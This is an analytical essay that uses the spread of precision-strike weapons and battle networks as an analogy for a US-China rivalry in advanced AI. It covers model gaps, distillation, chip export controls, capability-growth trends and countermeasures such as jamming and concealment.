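# The mature precision-strike regime as an analogy for rivals who both have advanced AI

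## What analysts mean by a mature precision-strike regime

A mature precision-strike regime is a military competition in which the main rivals all have precision weapons and the battle networks to use them. A precision weapon, or guided munition, is a bomb, shell, missile or drone that corrects its course to hit a chosen point or object. A battle network is the set of sensors, communications and command systems that finds targets and passes their locations to weapons. The United States built both on a large scale before anyone else, and for two decades after the 1991 Gulf War it fought opponents who had little to counter them with. American defence analysts asked early on what war would look like once rivals caught up, a condition they call "maturity".

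A Harvard study group observed in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) that states have already begun to build AI into their military postures and decision-making. Advanced AI here means systems near the current frontier that are used for intelligence, planning, cyber operations, research or the control of weapons. One country may have most of it for a while, and precision weapons offer one way to think about what happens when its rival has it too. How far to trust the comparison depends on how the precision-strike regime works in detail.

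### Soviet theory and American assessment

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union invested heavily in tanks, armoured vehicles and tactical aircraft, and by the late 1970s its commanders believed that they had much reduced the threat from NATO in Central Europe. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Assault Breaker programme, in which an airborne radar was to detect armoured columns moving up far behind the front and missiles were to release guided submunitions over them within minutes. By December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea could work. According to Barry Watts's *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013), the prospect of such weapons alarmed Moscow because they threatened to cancel out the previous decade's investment. Watts, a former air force officer, worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence research institute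 in Washington that published much of the American writing on the subject.

Soviet theorists called the general idea a "reconnaissance-strike complex". It combines precision weapons, advanced wide-area sensors, and automated command and control that links the two quickly enough to act almost in real time. No part is much use alone against a moving enemy. An accurate missile will still miss a column that drove off twenty minutes earlier, and detecting the column by radar doesn't help if the report takes twenty minutes to pass through headquarters. Soviet writers expected a force with all three parts to destroy targets ten times deeper behind the front than in the Second World War, with a 0.6 to 0.9 chance of a kill from a single shot.

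Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in May 1984 that new non-nuclear weapons would raise the destructive potential of conventional arms by at least an order of magnitude and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. A nuclear warhead's large blast compensates for inaccuracy, so a weapon that seldom misses can destroy a bridge or a command post with ordinary explosive. An American planning study had already argued in 1975 that conventional weapons with a "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in many circumstances. But accuracy doesn't make up for lower explosive power against deeply buried targets. Watts notes that the US Air Force's Massive Ordnance Penetrator has the explosive power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the lowest yield of an American tactical nuclear bomb is reportedly about 300 tons.

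Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took these writings more seriously than anyone else in Washington. Net assessment is the comparative study of how two rivals' forces, methods and institutions would fare against each other over the long term. Marshall later recalled that the Americans were laying the technical groundwork for a revolution in warfare while the Soviets were doing the thinking about it. His office concluded that further American investment in such systems would be useful because it would deepen Soviet anxiety. In December 1990, as US forces gathered in the Gulf, Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to put aside his work on the military balance in Europe and examine whether the Soviet theorists were right.

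Krepinevich concluded that they were. His assessment circulated in July 1992, and CSBA published it a decade later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002). The title is the Soviet term for what American writers soon called a revolution in military affairs. Such a revolution changes how wars are fought, and it happens when militaries combine new technology with new methods and organisations. Krepinevich held that technology alone was never enough, and his historical cases support this. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to exploit new weapons and neither gained a major advantage from them. Germany mastered armoured warfare before its neighbours and dominated land fighting from 1939 to 1942. The United States and Japan both mastered the aircraft carrier, so both became far more effective and neither dominated. The advantage of nuclear weapons was so plain that a race began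 almost at once.

One competitor gained a decisive lead only in the German case, and that lead lasted about three years. Krepinevich applied this lesson to the United States. He wrote that the country might prolong its near-monopoly for a time, but that keeping it over the long term "would seem impractical" because other industrial nations had the necessary technologies or could soon have them. The Gulf War had also set off a search for countermeasures.

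### The monopoly phase

Analysts call the earlier period, when only one side has the decisive technology, the monopoly phase. The 1991 Gulf War is the standard example for precision weapons. The F-117, a stealth aircraft, flew 2 percent of the sorties in the 43-day air campaign and struck 40 percent of the strategic targets, with a hit rate of 80 percent. A Pentagon advisory board later calculated that one ton of guided munitions typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones for each target killed and saved 35 to 40 tons of fuel.

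Watts reports both sets of figures, but the tonnage ratio is the better measure because it compares like with like. The F-117 percentages compare the aircraft's share of all sorties with its share of one class of targets that planners had reason to assign to it, so they don't show a twentyfold gain. The tonnage ratio also fits the "order of magnitude" that Ogarkov had predicted.

In the 1991 Gulf War, however, American air forces dropped more than 210,000 unguided munitions, and guided ones made up under 8 percent of the total. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the guided share was over 60 percent and the number of unguided munitions fell below 10,000. The total also fell, from more than 230,000 to fewer than 28,000, according to CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010). The two campaigns differed in length and purpose, so greater accuracy cannot explain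 the whole reduction.

The Americans still did not have a full reconnaissance-strike complex in 1991. On the first night of the war, an F-117 hit the main telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. Intelligence had located the building beforehand, a written order assigned it to the aircraft, and the pilot found it with an infrared sight. As Watts points out, American bombers had worked in essentially the same way over Germany and Japan. US forces did very poorly against moving targets, and had almost no success in destroying Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when a launcher had just revealed its position to nearby aircrews by firing.

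For this reason Watts separates "long-range" from "short-range" precision strike by whether the strike needs a battle network working in near-real time, rather than by distance. When a Reaper drone drops a short-range bomb on a Taliban commander, the strike counts as long-range because the drone's operators fly it from Nevada by satellite link.

The distinction affects how the technology spreads, because the weapons are much easier to get than the networks. When Watts was writing, the US Army was developing a guidance kit that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell, with a target price under $3,000. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of unguided shells land within 260 metres of the aim point, and the kit reduces that distance to 30 metres. A small state or a militia can use such a shell against an airfield or a port, whose position anyone can look up. But few countries could hit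 a moving ship or truck at long range.

### What maturity means

Watts uses Blitzkrieg to explain maturity. In this German method of fast armoured attack, tanks, radios and aircraft worked together. Germany used it to overrun Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. But Soviet armoured forces fought the Germans to a standstill in 1943, above all at Kursk, and by 1944 the US Army had a higher density of motorised troops operating with air support than the German army did. Armoured warfare was as powerful as before, but it no longer gave Germany quick victories because its enemies could do it too.

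By that standard, the precision-strike regime was still immature when Watts wrote in 2013. American forces had not yet faced an enemy with short-range guided weapons, let alone a comparable battle network. War games in the 1990s had assumed long-distance duels between opposing reconnaissance-strike complexes, but CSBA's summary *Precision Strike* reports, "This is not what has happened." The American lead lasted much longer than theorists had predicted, for reasons of need, cost and difficulty.

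Maturity therefore depends on the capabilities of rivals as well as those of the United States, so a rising count of American guided bombs does not measure it. CSBA argued in 2010 that nobody would really know what a mature regime looks like until US forces had made the changes needed to cope with an opponent that has many guided munitions and effective targeting networks. Maturity does not require equal capabilities. *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime* (Krepinevich, 2014) adopted a definition in which the major competitors have advanced sensors and precision weapons linked in a battle network, while minor powers and even some non-state groups have the same kinds of capability on a smaller scale.

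### What Krepinevich expected at sea

Krepinevich's 2014 study is the fullest attempt to describe such a regime before it arrived. He limited the study to the sea, partly to keep it manageable and partly because he saw the sharpest challenge to American interests in the Western Pacific and the Persian Gulf.

Krepinevich starts with the no-go zone, an area where an opponent's sensors and precision weapons make the likely losses too high to operate. A coastal power with good sensors, missiles, aircraft and mines can extend such a zone hundreds of miles from its shore. Where two rivals' zones overlap, the water becomes a no man's land in which neither can safely sail surface ships. Satellites and very long-range missiles could shrink whole oceans to what he calls "Mediterranean Size", a reference to the Second World War, when that sea was narrow enough that ships were easy to find from land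 bases. Warships would spend most of their time outside the enemy's reach and dash in briefly to launch strikes. Aircraft carriers would be at high risk unless their aircraft could fly much further than they did in 2014. Submarines would still be able to hide unless there was a breakthrough in detection.

The cost of long-range weapons shapes the fighting in the no man's land. Guidance makes a weapon accurate at any range, but longer range is still expensive. A Tomahawk cruise missile cost on average over $1.6 million, nearly 65 times as much as the kind of guided bomb that an aircraft must carry close to its target, which cost about $25,000. Even rich powers would have few long-range weapons and would need to use them carefully. They would therefore depend heavily on scouting, which for Krepinevich includes satellites, aircraft, drones, submarines and codebreaking. He describes a "hider-finder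 competition" between forces trying to go undetected or be misidentified and opponents using sensors to locate them, and he treats it as the key to everything else. A fleet that can no longer locate the enemy's ships will use scarce missiles on fixed targets of little value, while the enemy can sail into waters that would otherwise be deadly. Even a modest loss of scouting on one side might therefore give the other a disproportionate advantage, at least for a time.

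Krepinevich cautions, however, that an admiral has to know the enemy is blind before acting, and the effects of jamming or a cyber attack are hard to confirm from outside. The enemy may pretend to have lost his sensors so as to draw ships into an ambush.

Warships can stay out of harm's way, but merchant ships carrying badly needed supplies often cannot, and protecting them might become impractical. Krepinevich infers that economic self-sufficiency could be a major advantage in a long war. A country that depends on seaborne imports cannot simply wait, so it must plan for a short campaign, build up costly stockpiles, or both. Maurer (2023), in *The Future of Precision-Strike Warfare*, studies earlier military revolutions and comes to the compatible view that massed precision weapons may worsen stalemates, as each side destroys the other's ability to project power, and that great-power wars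 could drag on.

Krepinevich acknowledges that these expectations rest on little evidence. When he wrote, two major maritime powers had not fought each other for roughly seventy years. The evidence since then came from unequal contests such as the Falklands War and the two wars against Iraq, which he thought might prompt as many false conclusions as useful insights. No major conflict had pitted large numbers of missiles against missile defences, and American battle networks had worked only where hardly anyone attacked them. Naval analysts before 1914 at least had the Russo-Japanese War to study, and they still disagreed about its lessons. Krepinevich said he was aiming only for a picture "less cloudy than the competition's". His account is best read as careful reasoning from cost, geography and older naval history, and later wars can partly check it.

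### The analogy as an argument

The argument from analogy is that precision weapons gave a very large advantage while only one side had them, and that this advantage changed in kind as rivals acquired them. If advanced AI resembles precision weapons in the features that drove the change, an advantage in AI should change in a similar way once both sides have it. Nearly all the doubt is about this resemblance, which has to hold for each working part of the regime.

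| Working part | Precision weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A guided weapon that hits its aim point | A model that does a skilled task, such as finding software flaws or sorting satellite images |
| Surrounding system | Sensors, communications and command | Data, computing power, communications and the people who act on the output |
| Monopoly phase | The United States from 1991 | A period in which one country has clearly better systems |
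| Catching up | Rivals buy or build weapons, then networks | Rivals train, buy or copy comparable models |
| Countermeasures | Decoys, tunnels, jamming, movement | False data, concealment, attacks on models and their links |
| Exchange of fire | Salvoes against defences | Many automated attacks at once against automated defences |
| Adoption | New units, methods and commands | New working methods and changed organisations |
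| Crisis | Little warning, and a reward for firing early | Decisions too fast for people to check |

The analogy fits some rows better than others. A guided bomb has one use, but a single AI model may serve intelligence, planning and cyber operations, so rivals at parity in "AI" overall could still differ greatly in particular uses. The two columns also overlap, because AI can sort a battle network's sensor data or steer its drones. AI may therefore change the precision-strike regime while analysts are using that regime to predict AI's course. Unlike a guided bomb, an AI system may also help design its successor, which is the main reason to suspect that an AI lead could grow where a weapons lead levelled off.

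Most of the works behind the left-hand column do not make the comparison. Watts writes about precision weapons and their networks, and Maurer about conventional precision warfare. Writing in 2014, Krepinevich treats AI as one uncertainty within the regime, because it might let unmanned craft keep working after an enemy cuts their communications links. Their work supplies material for the analogy, but none of them should be counted as supporting it.

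Other writers connect precision weapons with AI, mostly as successive stages of one development. Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, predicted that guided munitions and battle networks would spread widely, and that the United States and its adversaries would then come to rely on autonomous systems. Robert Work, who became US deputy secretary of defense that year, later described "algorithmic warfare" as the next evolutionary step for battle networks in *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*. Dougherty, in *Beast in the Machine*, calls the spread of cheap precision weapons the first wave of a robotic revolution and the cause of the changes to follow. Muhammad (2025) reports in a review that Krepinevich, in a 2023 book, suggested that AI-enabled swarms could combine scouting, command and strike in an AI-driven reconnaissance-strike complex.

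Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, come closest to comparing the precision-strike regime with a rivalry in advanced AI. CNAS (2020) asked how American forces could keep their superiority when the two sides are roughly equal in guided munitions and can both use AI to improve their systems. Members of its project on robotic warfare had earlier suggested, in a reply in Breaking Defense, that robotics might begin a new regime with its own effects on deterrence and on stability in a crisis. Their comparison of regimes is brief, and the full analogy has to be assembled from these pieces.

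Experts and officials more often compare "superintelligence", meaning AI better than people at every intellectual task, to nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats that comparison as imperfect. One clear advantage of comparing AI to precision weapons instead is that their value depended heavily on networks, training and organisation, as the value of AI used by a military staff presumably does. An atomic bomb needed much less of this to be frightening.

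The history of precision strike suggests three outcomes to test. The first is that the leader's advantage may disappear. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, expected the American edge to erode as other countries and armed groups acquired precision weapons and developed countermeasures. In an earlier case, the United States and Japan competed in developing aircraft carriers, and both mastered them. If AI follows this course, comparable systems will largely offset each other, and numbers, geography and economic depth will matter more again.

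Alternatively, the advantage may shift to the side that is better at countermeasures and adoption. Adoption means turning an available technology into trained units, working methods and changed organisations. Krepinevich argued in 1992 that an advantage based on a single technology would probably be short-lived, and that the skill of integrating many systems and networks would be the hardest thing for a rival to copy. In AI, the sign of this outcome would be two sides getting very different results from similar models.

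The situation may instead become unstable. The Russian theorists whom Krepinevich summarised in 1992 expected that a defender who waited for the attack would steadily lose the ability to win, so even a defensive campaign might have to open with pre-emptive strikes. In later terms, they foresaw a growing first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. A growing first-strike advantage erodes crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains enough by attacking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Maurer's stalemate does not rule this out, since a war can begin with a rush to fire first and then settle into years of attrition. Until now, human involvement has slowed that rush. Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that human judgement, legal review and political oversight still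 limit even the most advanced precision-strike systems. If a government hands some of those steps to AI to keep pace with a rival that has done the same, these limits weaken on both sides.

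## How fast rivals catch up

In 2013, more than twenty years after the Gulf War, the United States was still almost the only country that could find and hit moving targets at long range. Watts thought this was perhaps the most striking fact about precision strike since the Cold War. American observers in the 1990s had expected rivals to copy the new way of fighting fairly quickly, and they had good precedents. The Royal Navy invented carrier aviation during the First World War, and the United States and Japan had overtaken it by the late 1930s. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended in 1949, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had reached parity in intercontinental nuclear arms. Theory also supported their expectation, since competing states have a strong incentive to imitate whichever military is most successful.

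### Why precision strike spread slowly

Watts gives two reasons for the delay. One is that other countries lacked either the need or the money. The United States had commitments worldwide, and after 2001 it fought two long wars against insurgents. Russia had the technical ability to build long-range reconnaissance-strike complexes, but after the Cold War it could not afford to invest heavily in them, and its operations in Chechnya and Georgia did not require them. France and Britain also had the ability, but their governments chose not to pay for them.

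The other reason is that it is hard to make weapons, sensors and command work together in combat. Even the Americans were slow to learn how. They failed against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and US special operations forces needed the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to develop a network that could find and strike individual al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders in real time. Most other countries had no such wars to learn from.

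When Watts wrote, Chinese engineers were adapting the DF-21, a ballistic missile, to hit an American aircraft carrier 1,000 kilometres or more from the coast. A carrier is harder to hit than a fixed target because it moves during the missile's flight. The missile needs updates on the ship's position, and the flight lasts only minutes. China could already threaten fixed targets on Taiwan with shorter-range missiles, which needed no such updates.

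Short-range guided weapons were spreading much more easily. Watts lists ten countries that made them, including Sweden, India and Iran, and many of those countries would sell to anyone who could pay. Buyers also did not have to rely on American GPS for guidance, because Russia had restored its own navigation system in 2011 and China and Europe were building theirs. Watts expected such weapons to spread widely within a decade. Larger weapons have since spread too, and by July 2026 conventional ballistic missiles were proliferating "at unprecedented speed", according to CNAS's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026).

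Even a rival that has caught up in weapons may gain less from them than expected. *Precision Strike Technology Goes Global*, a commentary in The Diplomat on Watts's study, accepted that the United States had led the field almost alone but doubted that China's missiles yet justified panic. Large organisations can be hard to disable because they tend to have spare capacity and people who can improvise, as the Allies found when they bombed the German economy in the Second World War.

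Watts's first reason does not apply to AI, because China has both the money and the motive. Steckler (2026), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes China as mobilizing its industrial and technological base to become a world-class military power. If an American lead in AI lasts, it will have to be because catching up is difficult or because the United States can withhold something China needs. Dividing military AI into three layers helps show which: access to a capable model, the computing power to run it at scale, and its integration into armed forces.

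### Access to a capable model

Chinese models have come close to the leading American ones on general tests. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

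Other estimates measure the gap in time. The software organisation Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that the lag could grow to nine months.

These numbers can't be neatly converted into one another. A benchmark score can rank two models without measuring how much more the better one can do, and a large gap in one skill can disappear in an average over many tests. For example, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States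 to a matter of weeks.

Three days after that report, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That result matters more to a military cyber command than a general average does.

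Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Like a short-range guided weapon on open sale, it gives buyers a capability they need not be able to build. It spreads even more easily than a weapon, since copies cost almost nothing and the developer cannot recall them. The United States benefits too. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. That would matter to armed forces wherever a somewhat weaker model is good enough.

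Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a strong model's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes this case and traces the practice through more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse many times an answer that took a lot of computing to produce.

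In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies made millions of requests to the models and used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. The agencies regard distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. They advise American companies to detect distillation requests and subtly alter the answers so that the copied material is less useful.

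China rejected the accusation within days, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusation groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

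The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the American view is right, blocking distillation effectively should noticeably widen the gap over the next few model releases. But the cause might still be hard to isolate, because the United States is tightening chip controls at the same time. Ahmed names export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation as reasons for the possible nine-month lag.

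Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It may also copy some skills and miss others. The American agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and they list software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking, among the skills it sought from American models. This might help explain why Kimi K3 did well overall but poorly in the cyber tests, though the evidence is only suggestive.

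### Computing power to run it at scale

AI models run on chips, so the supply of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. One copy may be enough to draft a plan, but searching thousands of networks for weaknesses or examining every new satellite image as it arrives takes far more copies.

In AI, the United States can withhold advanced chips from China. It restricts sales by companies such as Nvidia, and on 16 November 2026 it announced further limits. A Commerce Department rule issued the same day addresses remote access, in which Chinese companies use restricted chips over the internet without importing them. China's commerce ministry accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

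Satellite navigation is the nearest parallel in precision strike to advanced chips. Many guided weapons once depended on GPS, which the United States controlled, and other powers responded by building their own systems. China is now trying to do the same with chips. But a navigation signal remains good enough once it is accurate enough to guide a weapon, whereas a chip maker has to keep up with competitors whose products improve every year. The parallel is therefore a reason to expect Chinese substitutes eventually, but it doesn't show that they will soon be as good as competitors' chips.

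Smugglers are getting around the current export controls on chips. Trade data suggest that they moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Stewart also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, so the American position remains stronger.

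Falling prices weaken the controls in another way. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. An ability that needs a large data centre when it first appears may need much less a year or two later, so it is hard to deny to a rival for long. Bloomberg Intelligence judges that Chinese firms have also chosen leaner designs, which may sacrifice some performance. Chip controls should therefore most affect the newest models and the number of copies China can run.

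### Integration into forces

A model has military value only when units can use its output, much as a guided missile needed a battle network to hit a moving ship. This layer, military use, is the hardest to measure because no public leaderboard ranks armed forces by how well they use AI. Evidence from the US suggests slow progress. Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks in the US military's adoption of AI, ranging from technical faults to bureaucracy and testing requirements. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. If so, a lead in models may not produce a lead in military use, although American difficulties do not prove that China is doing better.

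### What a lag in months means

A few months would have mattered little in the spread of precision weapons, but AI is changing much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on its largely software-related tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

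Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the tasks the rival can handle are shorter than the leader's by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The next table applies the formula to several lags.

| Rival's lag | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Rival's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
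|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 2.7 hours |

A six-month lag matters more when progress is faster, because the ratio between the two rivals' time horizons grows even if the lag stays the same. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled around every seven months. At that rate, the leader's time horizon would have been only 1.8 times its rival's with a six-month lag.

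*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the same is true of the 3.6-month figure, the ratio for a twelve-month lag is between about 8 and 13. The time horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that shifts both sides' horizons by the same factor would not change the ratio between them.

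More seriously, the tests may not reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If real-world ability doubles more slowly, a given lag leaves a rival less far behind in ability than the table shows.

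Even a perfectly accurate ratio of task lengths would not be a ratio of military power. The guidance kit for artillery shells that Watts describes shows why. It cuts *c*, the distance from the aim point within which half the shells land, from 260 metres to 30, making the shells almost nine times as accurate. Their lethal radius is 50 metres. If misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance *R* is 1 − 2^(−(*R*/*c*)²). An unguided shell then has about a 2.5 percent chance of landing within 50 metres of its target, and a guided one about 85 percent, so the kit produces more than thirty times as many effective hits. But a further tenfold gain in accuracy, to 3 metres, would only raise the chance from 85 percent to nearly 100.

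AI tasks have similar thresholds. Suppose the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours and the model of a rival twelve months behind has one of 2.7 hours. Both models can usually sort a batch of images that would take an analyst twenty minutes, so the tenfold ratio hardly matters there. If finding a way into a certain network would take an expert fifteen hours, the leader's model will succeed fairly often and the rival's seldom. If a better-defended network would take an expert three months, neither model is likely to get in alone. The military effect of the lag depends on how many important tasks the leader's model can do fairly often and the rival's seldom can.

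The rival can also make up part of the difference by having officers break a long task into shorter ones and check each result, which takes longer but may produce the same plan. The ratio also leaves out how many copies of its model each side can run, how good its data is, and how the enemy responds. A model that completes a task half the time may still be too unreliable for a commander.

### Whether the American lead can last

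In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre, executive director of CNAS, argues that the United States held major leads in stealth and precision weapons but will have no such advantage in drones and AI, the technologies now changing warfare. His main example is the American campaign against Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and hit several radars. When Scharre wrote, the Iranian government still held power and controlled passage through the Strait of Hormuz. He concludes that the spread of affordable drones and AI lets smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight".

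The war supports this argument better for drones and missiles than for AI. Iran's launches show that a weaker country can acquire many long-range weapons and do real damage with them, mostly as Watts would have expected, but they are not evidence that Iran or anyone else can match the United States in frontier models. Scharre's claim that there will be no advantage in AI is also hard to reconcile with cyber tests in which the best American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3.

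The opposing argument, which underlies American export controls, is that a shortage of computing power will keep rivals from catching up. Its supporters can accept that models leak through open weights or distillation and still argue that a rival without enough advanced chips will struggle to train the next model or run many copies of the current one. China's exposure to supply disruptions supports this view, as does the warning that its models may fall further behind.

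But "exclusive" is too strong a word for the lead in AI. The United States kept a near-monopoly on precision strike for two decades, whereas estimates of China's lag in AI range from weeks to nine months. China already has capable models, and smuggling and falling prices both make it easier to run them. The lead would have to grow much larger to become exclusive, which might happen if AI speeds up AI research more on one side than on the other.

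On present evidence, Scharre is closer to the truth about access to AI, while supporters of chip controls have the better case about scale. The difference between access and scale would matter most in a long conflict. Krepinevich expected that even rich powers would have to ration their long-range missiles. A country short of chips would similarly have to ration its AI, choosing which networks to probe and which images to analyze.

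## Hiding, deception and jamming as answers to better targeting

A country that lags its rival in weapons or AI models can still make the rival's less useful. Most countermeasures interfere with the information a weapon needs rather than with the weapon itself, so it helps to trace that information from the first sighting of a target to the final damage assessment.

### The steps of an attack

| Step | What the attacker has to do | What can defeat it |
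|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is there | Tunnels, cover, radio silence, moving when no satellite is overhead |
| Identify | Tell a missile launcher from a lorry or a dummy | Decoys, disguise, false radio traffic |
| Locate | Fix its position closely enough to aim | Frequent movement |
| Pass on | Get the position to a weapon in time | Jamming, attacks on satellites, networks and headquarters |
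| Guide | Steer the weapon to the aim point | Jamming of navigation signals or control links |
| Assess | Find out whether the strike worked | Faked damage, fast repair |

The first five steps must all succeed before a weapon hits. If each independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the attack succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time. A defender who cuts any one step to 10 percent lowers the attack's chance of success to below 7 percent. Even if the attacker then perfected the other four steps, that chance would rise only to 10 percent. The defender can therefore choose whichever step is easiest to disrupt.

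American forces mastered guidance first. Watts notes that the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and over 5,100 were direct hits. But the crews had to see the target themselves before they could mark it with a laser.

The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991 failed at the earlier steps of targeting. Missile exhaust made each launch easy to detect, but the launcher could drive off within minutes, and from the air at night it looked much like a lorry or one of Iraq's decoys. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) counted 42 sightings by patrolling crews, who could pick out the launcher well enough to release weapons in only eight cases. The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher.

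Delay makes such a search much harder. After time *t*, a vehicle moving at speed *v* can be anywhere within *vt* of its starting point, so the area to search is up to π*v*²*t*². At 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 square kilometres after two minutes and about 1,260 after twenty, though roads and rough ground reduce both figures. AI can shorten the delay. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used it to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). These tools do not help against a launcher that no sensor has detected.

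Tunnels defeat the first step of targeting. China's missile force reportedly has about 5,000 kilometres of them. An attacker who knows where the tunnels run still doesn't know how many launchers are inside or which exit they will use.

Other countermeasures cut the connection between sensor and weapon. CNAS (2021) expected China and Russia to attack American information and command systems aggressively at the start of a war. It recommended dispersing those systems and limiting the effect of reversible attacks such as jamming, particularly in space. A force that loses its satellites and networks can use most of its guided weapons only against fixed targets. In Watts's terms, it has fallen back from long-range to short-range precision strike.

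### Jamming in Ukraine and the answer to it

Satellite-navigation signals are very faint at ground level, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. Russia jammed Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that the shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later. Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post described that May also put the later figure below 10 percent. A gun crew needs an average of about 1.4 shells per hit at 70 percent and about 17 at 6 percent, nearly twelve times as many. A Pentagon board had once credited guided munitions with a gain of 12 to 20 times over unguided ones, so jamming can cancel most of the benefit of guidance.

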